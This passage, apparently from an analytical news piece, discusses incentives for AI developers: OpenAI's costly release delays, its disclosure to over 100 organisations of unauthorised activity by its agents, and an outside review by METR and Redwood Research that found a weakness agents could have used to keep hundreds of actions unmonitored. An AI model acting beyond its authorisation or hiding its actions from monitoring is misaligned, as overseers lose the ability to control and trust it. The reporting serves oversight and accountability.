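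The models lost nothing they are known to value. OpenAI paid for the delays and lost whatever it would have earned from an October release. These losses give its managers and investors an incentive, which may encourage OpenAI to build more reliable models. But OpenAI imposed the losses on itself, and a developer that ran fewer tests might have found nothing wrong and released its model on time.

By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Leniency for self-reporting can encourage a company to make such disclosures. A developer can train a model to report its own misconduct, but, as with penalties, this corrects the model rather than giving it an incentive, unless the model values the leniency on offer.

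Outside checks make it harder for a developer to avoid these losses by not looking for problems. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.
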